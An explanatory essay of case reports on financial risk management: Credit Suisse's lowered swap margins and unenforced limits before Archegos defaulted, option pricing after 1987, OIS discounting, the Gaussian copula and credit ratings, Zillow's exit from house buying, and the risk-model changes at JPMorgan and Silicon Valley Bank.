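Until 2019, Archegos posted initial margin of 15% to 25% on its swaps, averaging 20%. In May 2019 it asked Credit Suisse to lower the margin, saying that another prime broker required less and combined its swaps and ordinary shares into a single margin call. Credit Suisse cut the standard rate to 7.5% and applied it to existing swaps too, so it had to return collateral it already held.

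There was a reasonable case for the decision. Archegos's swaps were then mainly bets that prices would fall, while its ordinary shareholdings were bets that they would rise, so the two partly offset each other. The bank calculated that the combined margin was almost three times what it would lose in a severe crash. The agreement also added 5 percentage points of margin on the part of any position above two days' trading in the share, and a further 8.5 points on the part above five days' trading. But the bank recorded these additions only in emails, set up no process to track them, and apparently never applied them, although Archegos's positions regularly passed the thresholds.

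The swap margins were also static, so they did not grow with the position as dynamic margins do. Suppose a fund opens a $100 million swap and the shares double in price. The bank pays the fund its $100 million gain as variation margin. The fund spends the money and defaults, and the shares fall 20%, from $200 million to $160 million, before the bank can sell them.

| Initial margin | Collateral at the start | Collateral after the shares double | Bank's loss |
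|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, static | $20 million | $20 million, or 10% of the position | $20 million |
| 20%, dynamic | $20 million | $40 million, or 20% | None |
| 7.5%, static | $7.5 million | $7.5 million, or 3.75% | $32.5 million |
| 7.5%, dynamic | $7.5 million | $15 million, or 7.5% | $25 million |

In this example, dynamic margin at the reduced rate protects the bank less than static margin at the old rate. A bank that switches to dynamic margin but keeps setting lower margin rates than its rivals has fixed only part of the problem.

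Archegos changed its bets early in 2020, and within weeks its positions as a whole were bets that prices would rise. By May its swaps were adding to the risk they had once offset. That removed the reason for the low margin, but the bank did not raise the rate again. By September the average swap margin was 5.9%, partly because share prices had risen and partly because the bank had accepted even lower rates on some trades.

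The same bank held Archegos's ordinary share portfolio through a US brokerage whose rules required at least 15% margin. Margin on that portfolio never fell below the minimum, even in the years when the negotiated rate on swaps collapsed. The rule protected the bank on the trades it covered, but it also made other trades more attractive, and Archegos moved its new bets to wherever margin was lower. By September 2020, swaps made up 74% of its $9.45 billion portfolio at the bank.

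### Limits that nobody enforced

Credit Suisse had several ways to notice the danger. Its credit risk department, which was independent of the traders, set two limits for Archegos. One capped potential exposure, a model's estimate, at 95% confidence, of the most the bank could lose if the client defaulted. The other capped the loss in a specified scenario, such as a 30% fall in share prices in developed markets.

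Potential exposure to Archegos reached $203 million in April 2020 and $528 million in August, against a limit of $20 million. The scenario loss reached $828 million in July, against a limit of $250 million. The business then argued for testing Archegos against a milder scenario called "Bad Week". The credit risk department agreed, but Archegos still exceeded the limit. In early 2021, the department lowered Archegos's credit rating but, in the same review, raised its exposure limit to $50 million and its scenario limit to $500 million. JPMorgan's managers had also responded to limit breaches in 2012 by raising the limits.

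Staff discounted the exposure model's warnings, with some reason, because its results became erratic after the bank changed the method in January 2020. But its estimates could also be far too low. On 5 March 2021, three weeks before the default, it estimated the bank's potential exposure to Archegos at about $220,000.

The contract also let the bank demand more initial margin at three days' notice. The bank never used this right without Archegos's agreement, and staff thought of it as a "nuclear" option that could end the relationship. In February 2021 the credit risk department wanted another $1 billion. The head of the business's own risk unit, who had previously managed sales to Archegos, replied that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business". The bank asked for $750 million and got $500 million, most of it money that Archegos already had on deposit there.

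That month the bank's engineers calculated that the dynamic rules for Archegos's ordinary shares would require another $3 billion in margin if applied to its swaps. The same manager asked for a less strict version, which required about $1.3 billion. Archegos ignored the proposal. On 8 March a committee of senior managers decided to ask for $250 million if there was no progress by the middle of the next week. Between 11 and 19 March, with the proposal still unanswered, the bank paid Archegos $2.4 billion in variation margin.

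The bank owed that money under the contract. In its 2023 penalty notice, the Prudential Regulation Authority said the bank could have used its right to raise initial margin earlier and might have kept some or all of the money. All else equal, the extra $3 billion would have covered a little over half of the final loss. But Archegos might instead have defaulted sooner or taken its business elsewhere, and the Credit Suisse report declined to estimate how much the bank could have saved.

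In the week of 22 March 2021, shares in ViacomCBS and other companies that Archegos had bet on fell sharply. Credit Suisse demanded more than $2.8 billion in collateral on 25 March, Archegos could not pay, and the bank declared it in default the next morning. Credit Suisse had earned about $16 million from Archegos in 2020, so its loss of about $5.5 billion equalled more than 340 years of revenue at that rate. Archegos's prime brokers together lost roughly $10 billion.

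In October 2020, Archegos told Credit Suisse that the bank was the fund's only prime broker that neither used dynamic margin on swaps nor set a single margin for swaps and shares together. If that was true, the other banks had kept more of the protection that lenders neglected in 1998. Archegos had an interest in what the bank believed, but in February 2021 the credit risk department's director for hedge funds also wrote that he suspected the bank was lending more against swaps than its competitors.

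### A warning twelve months earlier

In March 2020 another hedge fund client, Malachite Capital Management, had collapsed and cost Credit Suisse $214 million. The bank had earned $6.85 million from Malachite over six years. Its internal auditors found that staff had paid too little attention to limit breaches, that static margin had been too low, and that the bank had not used its right to call for more margin.

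The Credit Suisse report lists these weaknesses again in the Archegos case, under the heading "Failure to Learn from the Past". After Malachite, the bank had looked for similar clients in the business involved and found none. It had also shortened the time that clients had to make late payments, tried a form of dynamic margin with 30 clients, and set up the committee that later discussed Archegos.

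Most of this work covered only one type of trade. Staff searched for dangerously concentrated positions among clients of the business that had dealt with Malachite, but left out swaps like those of Archegos because they considered them simpler. Knight Capital had made a similar mistake after its 2011 loss, when it fixed its quoting system but did not change its router.

The committee was a broader change because it could review any client of the investment bank. It discussed Archegos at its first meeting, in September 2020, but set no deadline for fixing the breaches. One member later said it had no "teeth". A later internal audit found that the bank had declared some of its post-Malachite actions complete too early and that others did not work properly, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority.

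A Credit Suisse executive had attributed the bank's good showing in 2008 to lessons from 1998. Comparing many banks across the two crises is a better test of that idea than one bank's account of itself. Even if he was right, those lessons did not protect the bank in 2021, perhaps partly because experienced people had left. The report describes how the bank replaced senior risk staff with less experienced ones and gave each analyst more clients.

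Forgetting cannot be the whole explanation, though. The same credit analyst covered both Malachite and Archegos, and he remembered the lesson. In September 2020 he warned his supervisor that the people he would trust to "push back" had gone. The managers who could have acted on the lesson did not want to lose the client.

### After 2021

The bank changed its margin terms quickly after the loss. It had begun moving clients to dynamic margin in September 2020 but had moved only four by the time Archegos defaulted. It moved 195 in the next 90 days. By July 2021 all its US swap clients were on dynamic margin, and the bank had stopped accepting new swap clients on static terms. In September 2020 its IT staff had also proposed a $150,000 update that would have made margin on long-dated swaps follow the value of the position, but the bank never paid for it. Clients would have had to agree to either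 change, which may explain some of the delay, but nearly 200 agreed once the bank insisted.

There was little time to see whether the new margin policy would last under competitive pressure, because Credit Suisse announced in November 2021 that it would leave most of its prime brokerage business. UBS took over the whole bank in June 2023 after its customers lost confidence. In July 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Credit Suisse's two British firms £87 million.

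In December 2024 the Basel Committee published new guidelines on the risk that a trading partner defaults. Under them, banks should investigate clients before and during the relationship, match margin to the client's risk, use several measures of exposure and act on breaches. The guidelines replaced a January 1999 paper on sound practices, which had been in place for almost 26 years. The margins that paper was meant to support fell during that time, so the age of guidance is a poor measure of whether banks follow it.

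Hedge funds' leverage in 2025 was near its highest since the Federal Reserve's data began in 2013. In September of that year the Bank of England published a discussion paper on setting minimum margins for loans against British government bonds, on which hedge funds often posted none. Under a compulsory minimum, funds could not use the argument that won Archegos its discount, because no bank covered by the rule could accept a lower margin. Funds could still move to trades that the rule does not cover, as Archegos did when it moved from shares to swaps.

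## Case reports: pricing and credit models after 1987 and 2008

Competition wore down the margins that banks charged hedge funds, because laxer terms won clients. Among dealers who quote prices to one another, competition can instead push them toward better pricing methods. A dealer with a poor method sells some contracts too cheaply and pays too much for others, and its rivals keep trading with it until it stops mispricing them. Dealers changed how they price derivatives (contracts whose value depends on the price of something else) after the stock market crash of October 1987 and again after the credit crisis began in 2007. No rule required either change, and both have lasted.

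### Option prices after the 1987 crash

An option is the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) something at a fixed price, called the strike. A put on a share index with a strike 9% below today's level works like insurance, since it pays out only if the index falls by more than 9%.

Dealers have priced options with the Black-Scholes formula since the 1970s. For an index option, most of the inputs are easy to look up: the level of the index, the strike, the time left and the interest rate. The exception is volatility, which measures how much the index will move. Traders therefore enter the option's market price and solve for the volatility that would produce it, called the implied volatility. They also negotiate prices in implied volatility. In an example from MacKenzie and Spears (2014), *‘A device for being able to book P&L’*, one trader offers to buy at 20%, another offers to sell at 24%,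 and they agree on 22%.

The formula assumes that the index has a single volatility and never jumps. If so, all index options with the same expiry date should have the same implied volatility, whatever their strikes. Rubinstein (1994), in *Implied Binomial Trees*, tested this on S&P 500 options from April 1986 to August 1992. Each day he took two calls with four to seven months to run, one with a strike about 9% below the index and one about 9% above. He then found the single volatility that minimized the formula's percentage error on the two options. Whatever volatility was used, the formula would misprice at least one of them by at least that much.

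| Year | Smallest possible error (median) |
|---|---|
| 1986 | 0.7% |
| 1987 | 1.6% |
| 1988 | 7.0% |
| 1989 | 7.7% |
| 1990 | 11.2% |
| 1991 | 13.1% |
| 1992 | 15.3% |

In 1986 the implied volatility of the index calls Rubinstein measured ran from about 18.5% at the low strike to 17% at the high one. By 1992 it ran from about 19% to 12.5%. Arbitrage ties the price of a call to the price of a put with the same strike, so low-strike puts had become expensive too. Rubinstein called the cause "crash-o-phobia". In the week of the 1987 crash the index fell by about 20% and implied volatilities typically tripled or quadrupled, so people who already owned low-strike puts made huge profits at the expense of those who had sold them.

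Suppose one dealer in 1992 still priced every six-month option at a volatility of 16%, with the index at 100 and, for simplicity, interest rates at zero. At that volatility, the formula values a put with a strike of 91 at $1.22, compared with $1.82 at the 19% other dealers use for it. Rivals would buy the put and resell it for 60 cents more. The dealer would also pay up to $1.52 for a call with a strike of 109, which other dealers sell for $0.81. It would lose on both trades and build up a large position that loses money in a crash.

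These losses are measured at market prices, which may overstate the danger. According to Jackwerth and Rubinstein (1996), option prices after the crash implied that a fall of about 36% in a year was 10 times likelier than under the standard assumption, and a fall of about 46% was 100 times likelier. Those figures mix the real chance of a crash with how much investors will pay to avoid one. Jackwerth (1997), in *Recovering Risk Aversion from Option Prices and Realized Returns*, tried to separate the two and found that investors' apparent attitude to risk changed shape dramatically around the crash, in a way that is hard to explain with standard theory. A patient dealer could perhaps have profited by selling the expensive puts, but it would have needed enough money to meet daily losses whenever prices moved against it and to survive the next crash.

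The pattern has not gone away. In *Joint Calibration of the Volatility Surface and Variance Term Structure*, Yoo (2025) examined S&P 500 options from January 1996 to August 2025. Among those with more than 30 days to run, puts with the lowest strikes had an average implied volatility of 34.3%, against 17.4% for calls with the highest strikes. The gap varies, and *Taming of the skew sparks new debate over 0DTEs* reported that it had fallen by around half since mid-2022, when S&P 500 options began to expire every day. In August 2026, one measure of the gap was at its lowest since mid-2024 because investors were selling their hedges and buying calls, according to Xu (2026) in *Week of 8/10/2026*, a note from the options exchange Cboe. Even then, puts that protect only against a very deep fall were relatively expensive compared with the previous five years.

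*Explaining Asset Pricing Puzzles Associated with the 1987 Market Crash* (Benzoni, Collin-Dufresne and Goldstein, 2010) offers a reason why one day's losses could change prices for decades. In its model, the economy is in either a good state, where the kind of shock that causes a crash comes about once in 2,000 years, or a bad one, where it comes about once in 29. Investors can't see which state they are in and judge it from the crashes they observe. Because a crash is about 70 times likelier in the bad state, a single crash would cut investors' confidence that the state is good from 99% to about 59%. The yearly chance they give to another crash would rise from about 0.08% to 1.5%. Confidence recovers slowly, because most years in the bad state pass without a crash too. If the economy never changed state, investors would need about 120 years without a crash to become 99% sure again. The economists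 built the model to reproduce the lasting change in prices, so its fit is only modest evidence for their explanation.

Some quants, as banks call their mathematical modellers, built new models consistent with the pattern, including the one in *The Volatility Smile and Its Implied Tree*, which used prices from January 1994. But many traders kept the Black-Scholes formula and gave each option its own volatility. This is inconsistent, since one index can't have a dozen volatilities at once, but it works well. In Yoo's tests, no hedge built from a more elaborate model beat the traders' method on average. The traders' change may have lasted partly because it was so easy to make. Exchanges and regulators responded to the same crash with market-wide trading halts, which took years of rule-making.

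### The discount rate after 2007

The discount rate is the interest rate used to convert a future payment into its value today. Until the financial crisis, dealers discounted swaps, which are contracts to exchange future payments, at Libor, an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from each other without collateral. Dealers treated Libor as nearly risk-free because it was usually only about 0.1 percentage points above the overnight index swap (OIS) rate, which reflects the cost of overnight borrowing. The gap widened in August 2007, when banks stopped trusting one another, and exceeded 3.5 percentage points in October 2008.

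The choice of discount rate matters because the side that owes money on a swap posts cash as collateral, and the side holding the cash pays the overnight rate on it. Suppose dealer B owes dealer A $100 million in five years, when the OIS rate is 3% and Libor is 3.5%. The debt is worth $86.26 million today if discounted at OIS. If B posts that sum, it grows at 3% to $100 million and settles the debt. The debt is worth $84.20 million if discounted at Libor, and that sum grows at 3% to only $97.61 million.

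If A kept using Libor, it would consider $85 million a good price for the promise, and a rival could buy it and gain $1.26 million at once. A would also accept about $84.2 million to take on a similar debt, although paying it off would cost $86.26 million. As with the dealer that underpriced puts, other firms would be eager to make the trades that lost A money.

Dealers were already using OIS to value trades with collateral when *LCH.Clearnet considers revaluing $212 trillion swap portfolio* reported that the main clearing house for swaps might do the same. A clearing house stands between the two sides of a trade and bears the loss if one defaults. After Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, LCH.Clearnet had to hedge and auction $9 trillion of the bank's swaps. It asked its members how they would value their bids in another such auction, and they said most bids would use OIS (LCH.Clearnet,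 *OIS discounting valuation adjustment*, 2010). On 29 June 2010 it switched its dollar, euro and sterling swaps to OIS. LCH.Clearnet (2010) put its total portfolio at $218 trillion when it announced the move. Yen swaps followed from October 2011, as LCH.Clearnet (2011) had announced that August.

A spokesperson told FOW, in *OIS on the rise in swap market, but not yet in futures*, that the reason was not so much direct customer demand as "the way the market's going". The dealers had therefore moved first, and the clearing house then made it hard for anyone to hold out, because it used the new values to set how much cash each member paid or received each day. The cost was also low. *LCH.Clearnet re-values $218 trillion swap portfolio using OIS* quoted the clearing house as calling the changes in valuation "relatively small". In 2020 clearing houses replaced the overnight rates for dollars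 and euros with newer ones, but they kept discounting at the rate paid on collateral.

### The Gaussian copula and mortgage securities

The Gaussian copula failed more publicly than either of these methods, but banks kept using it. Its main use was to value collateralised debt obligations, or CDOs. A CDO pools bonds or loans and sells claims on them in slices, called tranches. The lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the highest loses money only when those below it are gone. The top tranche is therefore at risk mainly when many loans default together.

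MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, trace the model to Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist who worked on it between 1987 and 1991. He imagined a very large pool of equal loans. Each has the same probability of default, p, and one number, the correlation ρ, describes how closely the values of any two borrowers' assets move together. The probability that no more than a fraction x of the loans default is

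P(L ≤ x) = N( [√(1 − ρ) · N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)] / √ρ )

where L is the fraction that default, N is the cumulative normal distribution (the bell curve's running total) and N⁻¹ is its inverse. Changing the correlation leaves the average number of defaults alone but changes how often they come in bunches. The formula gives these probabilities that more than 20% of the loans default:

| Correlation | If each loan has a 2% chance of default | If each loan has a 10% chance of default |
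|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.004% | 6.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7% | 14.6% |
| 0.8 | 3.0% | 15.6% |

David X. Li, a quant who worked at Canadian banks, extended the approach to model when each borrower defaults as well as whether it does. He used a copula, which combines separate probabilities into a joint one. Actuaries had used copulas to model how a person's risk of dying rises after their husband or wife dies. *Recipe for Disaster* (Salmon, 2009) made Li's formula famous as a cause of the 2008 crisis.

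MacKenzie and Spears, sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, think that Salmon blamed the wrong people. Some investment bank desks that used Li's version lost around a billion dollars, which a large bank can survive. The ruinous losses were on CDOs built out of mortgage securities, which the rating agencies assessed with simpler models like Vasicek's. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these CDOs, AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

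The agencies had little data on how mortgage securities default together. In 2001 Standard & Poor's (S&P) set the correlation between securities of the same type at 0.3, the figure it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies took default probabilities from records that began in the 1990s, a period when house prices rose almost continuously and there was only one fairly mild recession. The table suggests that errors in default probability could do more harm than errors in correlation. If the true probability of default was 10% rather than 2%, the risk to a tranche that starts losing money at 20% defaults rises about twentyfold, even with the correlation unchanged. Correlation matters more for the safest tranches. With a default probability of 10%, raising the correlation from 0.3 to 0.8 lifts the chance that more than 40% of the loans default from 2.5% to 9.6%.

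Separate teams inside the rating agencies rated the mortgage securities and the CDOs made from them, so the CDO team took the mortgage team's ratings as given. Banks could download S&P's model and check that a planned CDO would get a large AAA tranche. Two of the people MacKenzie and Spears interviewed had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still pass. High yields usually mean high risk, so the programs in effect searched for the risks that the agencies' models missed.

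### Why banks kept a model their staff distrusted

MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews, 29 of them with quants. They interviewed eight of the quants before the crisis began in the summer of 2007, and five of those eight gave an opinion of the copula. Four criticised it, and the fifth, a young quant at a hedge fund, came closest to defending it but also said that it underestimated extreme events. The sample is small, but the crisis could not have influenced these opinions.

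One complaint about the copula was that it could not match market prices with a single correlation. Traders had to use a higher figure for the safest tranche than for the middle ones, even though the correlation was supposed to describe the whole pool. Similarly, after 1987, Black-Scholes could no longer match option prices with a single volatility. But option traders could calculate the cost of hedging an option, which anchored its price. With the copula, one quant said in January 2007, everyone agreed on roughly the same price because they used the same model with roughly the same inputs.

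Bonuses were a large part of why banks kept the standard copula, which one quant described as "a device for being able to book P&L", meaning profit and loss. If a trader sold a ten-year deal worth $95 for $100, the bank could record the $5 profit on the first day or spread it over ten years. Traders wanted it on the first day, since few expected to stay for ten years. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, auditors became stricter about early profits and wanted prices or inputs they could observe in the market. They accepted correlations traders had worked out from market prices with the standard copula. They also wanted proof that the trader had hedged the deal, and risk controllers usually judged hedges by the same model.

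Other routines pushed in the same direction. Each month a service called Totem sent trading desks imaginary CDOs to price, then showed them the other desks' prices. Desks whose prices were too far from the average didn't receive these results, and internal accountants took a price near the average as a good sign. J.P. Morgan's quants invented the version of the copula that became standard, but the bank didn't adopt it for its own valuations until a year later, when it did so because everyone else was using it.

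One quant thought that a better model might have lost money for years, because its hedges would look wrong as long as other dealers set prices with the copula. After 1987, an option dealer that raised the price of crash insurance before its rivals only sold less of it, whereas a CDO desk that abandoned the copula early could have lost money, its auditors' approval and its traders. Competition gives dealers a reason to use the same model as their rivals, whether or not it is the best one.

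The copula's problems were visible before 2007. On 5 May 2005 S&P cut the credit ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk, and many hedge funds and some banks lost heavily on CDO trades. On some days no correlation could reproduce the market's prices, so the standard models stopped working. The trouble passed, and the dominant practice did not change. The same failure lasted longer in the larger crisis, and quants responded by changing one assumption. The old model assumed that lenders recover 40% of what a defaulting company owes, and the new version assumed that they recover less when the economy is bad. This fixed the immediate problem on most days, and the copula was still dominant when MacKenzie and Spears published. By then the market had shrunk greatly, leaving less profit to pay for a replacement.

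### What rating agencies changed

Issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their securities. *Rating Shopping in the CMBS Market* (Cohen 2011) describes how banks that sell commercial mortgage securities can hire only the agencies that offer the best ratings. According to Money and Banking's *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest*, structured securities such as CDOs were Moody's largest source of revenue from 2000 to 2008, and they defaulted unusually often for their ratings.

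After the crisis, the rating agencies revised their methods. In 2009, S&P tightened its criteria for CDOs of corporate debt so that a AAA tranche should survive a slump as severe as the Great Depression. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules and created an SEC office to inspect the rating agencies every year. The European Union began to license the agencies and put them under a single supervisor in 2011. These changes affected models, paperwork and supervision, but issuers still chose and paid their raters. The US Senate had voted for a board that would assign agencies to deals, but the final law only directed the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it.

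Ratings of commercial mortgage securities, which finance offices, shops and blocks of flats, became less generous at first. Chu and Rysman (2019) estimated how much agencies had biased their ratings in favour of issuers and found that the bias shrank after the crisis.

Issuers stopped hiring S&P for much of its business in that market after July 2011, when it withdrew its ratings from a $1.5 billion deal at the last moment because it had found inconsistencies in its own calculations. Baghai and Becker, in *Reputation and Competition in the Credit Ratings Market*, compared S&P's later ratings with those that other agencies gave to the same securities, which controls for differences in quality between deals. S&P became more lenient than its rivals and won back some of the business. The leniency was greatest on large deals and for important issuers, according to Becker, in *Reputations and credit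 ratings*. S&P thus had a commercial reason to loosen its standards after losing business over a mistake in its model, as banks did when they cut margins to win back hedge funds. In January 2015 the SEC barred S&P from rating the main type of these securities for a year.

The evidence on corporate loans is more mixed. Collateralised loan obligations, or CLOs, are CDOs made of loans to companies that already have a lot of debt. *Are CLO Collateral and Tranche Ratings Disconnected?* (John Griffin and Jordan Nickerson, 2023) covers the first months of the Covid pandemic, when S&P and Moody's downgraded about 25% of the loans in CLOs but only about 2% of the tranches by value. Griffin and Nickerson argue that the agencies' own methods pointed to many more downgrades. The agencies could reply that lower tranches absorb losses first, and that the top-rated tranches came through 2020 without losses.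 But the recovery was unusually quick and had heavy support from governments and central banks, so 2020 was not much of a test of whether the ratings were right.

Dodd-Frank removed ratings from federal rules but left insurance rules to the states, whose regulators still let ratings determine how much capital an insurer needs. Demand for generous ratings grew there, and some of the pressure has moved to private ratings, which only the issuer and its investors see and which US life insurers use widely. When analysts at the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, graded a sample of privately rated securities, their grades were on average nearly three steps lower than the agencies'. That could mean that the agencies were generous or that the analysts were strict, and only defaults will show which. In 2025 researchers at the Bank for International Settlements,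 which serves central banks, warned that smaller agencies have a commercial incentive to rate these investments favourably. Since January 2026 the association's analysts have had a procedure for challenging ratings that look far too high.

### Zillow's exit from house buying

Zillow, a US property website, changed its practices more completely than any bank or rating agency did. In 2018 it began buying houses directly from owners, making minor repairs and reselling them. It used models to estimate what each house would sell for several months later. In 2021 it raised its offers to win more business, and in the third quarter it bought 9,680 houses and sold 3,032. By then, house prices were rising more slowly than the models had predicted.

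Even a model that is right on average can lose money this way. Suppose 200 houses are each worth $400,000, and the model values half of them 5% too high and half 5% too low. If the owners know roughly what their houses are worth, they accept the high offers and refuse the low ones. The company then buys 100 houses for $420,000 each and overpays by $2 million, although the model's average error is zero. Option dealers who use the wrong volatility have the same problem, but they can check their prices against other dealers' quotes within seconds, whereas Zillow had to wait months to see what a house would sell for.

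On 2 November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close its house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down its houses by $304 million in the third quarter and expected further losses. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said that house prices had proved far harder to forecast than the company had expected. No regulator had ordered Zillow to act. It could leave that business because its main one was selling advertising to estate agents. It went on publishing its estimates of house prices, because errors in them cost it little.

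Opendoor, a Zillow rival whose main business was buying houses, stayed in the market and lost $928 million in the third quarter of 2022, after rising interest rates had weakened prices. That August, Zillow had agreed to send Opendoor the sellers who wanted a quick cash offer, so Zillow could still earn money from them without owning their houses.

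## Case reports: banks that changed a risk model when it showed a breach

Zillow stopped using its price models to buy houses because they had cost it money. A bank can also be tempted to drop a model that works, if the model shows more risk than the bank's limits allow. The bank can sell some positions, raise the limit or change the model, and changing the model may cost nothing that day. JPMorgan Chase changed a model in January 2012, and Silicon Valley Bank changed an assumption in one in April 2022.

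### JPMorgan's new value-at-risk model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe bonds. It also ran a portfolio of credit default swaps, which insure against a borrower's default. In December 2011 senior managers told the office to shrink this portfolio so that the bank would need less capital under new rules. They also wanted the office to keep trading costs low and still profit if companies went bankrupt. The traders tried to do all this by selling insurance on safer companies to help pay for insurance on riskier ones. In three months the portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion to $157 billion (Zeissler, Bennett and Metrick 2014, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale Z*).

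In January 2012 JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office exceeded its value-at-risk limit for four days in a row and pushed the bank over its own limit. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the chief risk officer approved a temporary rise in the bank-wide limit from $125 million to $140 million, until the end of the month. On 30 January the office began using a new model. A Senate subcommittee found that the office's reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million.

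Staff in the office had argued that the old model overstated the portfolio's risk. That was a legitimate reason to propose a new one, and the bank's Model Review Group, which was separate from the office, did examine the replacement. But the bank's own task force, which reported in January 2013, found several faults in how the group did so:

- The model's author had never built a value-at-risk model before.
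- The group required only limited testing against past results.
- It knew that staff had to copy data by hand from one spreadsheet to another. It approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the work, which the office never did.
- The office pressed for a quick decision, and the task force thought the group might have overlooked flaws as a result.

One spreadsheet also contained a mistake. To estimate volatility, it measured how far a rate had moved since the previous day, as a percentage. The author meant to divide each move by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided by their sum. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so every move came out at half its proper size:

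intended: (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]

actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

Here is the effect on four invented daily moves.

| Move in the rate | Divided by the average | Divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 2.00% to 2.10% | +4.88% | +2.44% |
| 2.10% to 1.95% | −7.41% | −3.70% |
| 1.95% to 2.05% | +5.00% | +2.50% |
| 2.05% to 2.00% | −2.47% | −1.23% |
| Volatility (standard deviation) | 5.24% | 2.62% |

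Suppose a portfolio loses $10 million each time the rate rises by 1% of its level. At 95% confidence, value at risk is 1.645 times the volatility, or about $86 million with the right formula and $43 million with the wrong one. A desk with a $60 million limit would have breached it, but would seem to be well within it under the wrong formula.

The mistake probably does not explain the whole fall from $132 million to $66 million, even though that figure also halved. The new model also used a different method, and the office's figure included its other investments.

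On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan went back to the old model and raised its published figure for the office's average value at risk in the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The old model would not have prepared the bank for the loss on 10 April either, when the portfolio lost about $400 million in a day, three times the corrected average. But it would have continued to show the office over its limit while the traders were still buying.

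The office also had a limit on a simpler measure, the amount it would lose if the price of default insurance rose by 10% on every position at once. The portfolio broke that limit on 22 March, and Ina Drew, who ran the office, responded the next day by ordering the traders to stop trading. Zeissler and colleagues describe this limit as the only one that the office's management heeded.

The traders also changed how they measured their losses. Many firms value a derivative halfway between the prices at which dealers will buy and sell it. As losses grew, the traders began to use whichever end of that range made the losses look smaller. JPMorgan later cut its reported first-quarter revenue by $660 million.

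### What JPMorgan changed

JPMorgan Chase replaced the managers responsible and took back as much pay as its rules allowed from the people most directly involved. The board halved Dimon's pay for the year, to $11.5 million. According to the bank's *Form 8-K* (2013), a filing for investors, the directors also wanted regular reports on model approvals and on how managers responded to large breaches, and a say in hiring or firing the chief risk officer. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, said that the bank had strengthened the model review group, tightened its risk limits and reviewed all its value-at-risk models for market risk (IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*). In March 2014 the bank said it would merge the Chief Investment Office back into its treasury department, the usual arrangement at other banks.

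Most of these changes covered models and limits outside the portfolio that had lost the money. The bank began many of them before regulators ordered it to act, though several regulators were already investigating. On 14 January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered the bank to correct its controls. The OCC's criticisms included how the bank developed and introduced models. JPMorgan said that many of the required actions matched its own plans. That autumn it paid five regulators a total of $1.02 billion.

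Nearly all the evidence that the bank carried out these changes comes from the bank itself and dates from the first two years. The Senate subcommittee reported in March 2013, too early to test them. The case study by Zeissler and colleagues, last revised in July 2015, gives no end date for the orders and no outside check on the new model controls. Supervisors keep their examination findings confidential, so those controls could weaken without outsiders knowing for years. A regulator's decision to lift its order would show only that the bank had satisfied it by that date.

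In April 2013 JPMorgan disclosed that it had changed its model for the same portfolio again. The new model was at least the fourth the bank had used since January 2012, according to a news story reposted by the advocacy group Better Markets (*JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, 2013). The bank said it wanted to measure the portfolio in the same way as similar products in its investment bank. That is a sensible reason, and the number of changes alone is weak evidence that the bank was still choosing models for their results.

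Supervisors also missed chances to act. The OCC did not follow up when the bank reported the January breaches and gave notice of the new model. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General found that, years before the loss, the New York Fed had identified risks in the investment office and planned to examine it, but never did (Federal Reserve OIG (2014)).

### Silicon Valley Bank's deposit assumption

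Silicon Valley Bank took deposits mainly from technology companies and their investors, and put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. To measure this risk, the bank estimated its economic value of equity, the present value of what it owns minus the present value of what it owes. It set a limit on how far this could fall if rates rose.

How much a bank loses when market rates rise depends on how long depositors leave their money there. Customers who stay at a low deposit rate give the bank a cheap source of funds, which offsets some of its loss on bonds. Most deposits have no end date, so the bank has to estimate how long they will stay. Modellers express this estimate as a duration, roughly the percentage by which an asset or debt loses value when rates rise by one percentage point.

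A hypothetical bank has $100 of assets, $92 of deposits and $8 of equity. Its assets have a duration of 3, so they lose $6 if rates rise by two points.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in the value of deposits | Fall in equity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $3.68 | $2.32, or 29% |
| 3 | $5.52 | $0.48, or 6% |
| 0 (customers leave at once) | None | $6.00, or 75% |

With a limit of 15%, the bank can end its breach by changing the assumed duration from 2 to 3, even though its bonds and deposits stay the same.

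The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review found that Silicon Valley Bank had also changed a risk model when it showed a breach. The bank had broken its long-term interest-rate limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022, with rates rising, it assumed that deposits would stay longer, which lowered the reported risk but not the actual risk. The bank supported the change with a deposit study, but the Federal Reserve considered the assumption unsupported. The deposits had grown too quickly to have much history, the customers were unusual, and higher rates tend to make depositors leave sooner. The bank also removed hedges that would have gained value as rates rose.

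On 8 March 2023 the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling bonds and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March. In the table's terms, the duration of many deposits had turned out to be close to zero.

Silicon Valley Bank's changed assumption did not cause the original losses, because the bank had already bought most of the bonds. It removed a reason to sell or hedge them, whereas JPMorgan's new model gave traders room to add to a position. Selling in April 2022 would have meant taking an immediate loss, but rates were much lower then than a year later. The bank might have failed anyway, because so many of its customers had deposits above the insured limit and could withdraw them together.

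Federal Reserve supervisors noticed weaknesses in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations, but did not issue a formal finding until November 2022, seven months after the change. They also planned to lower the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they finished.

### Reviewing the reviewers

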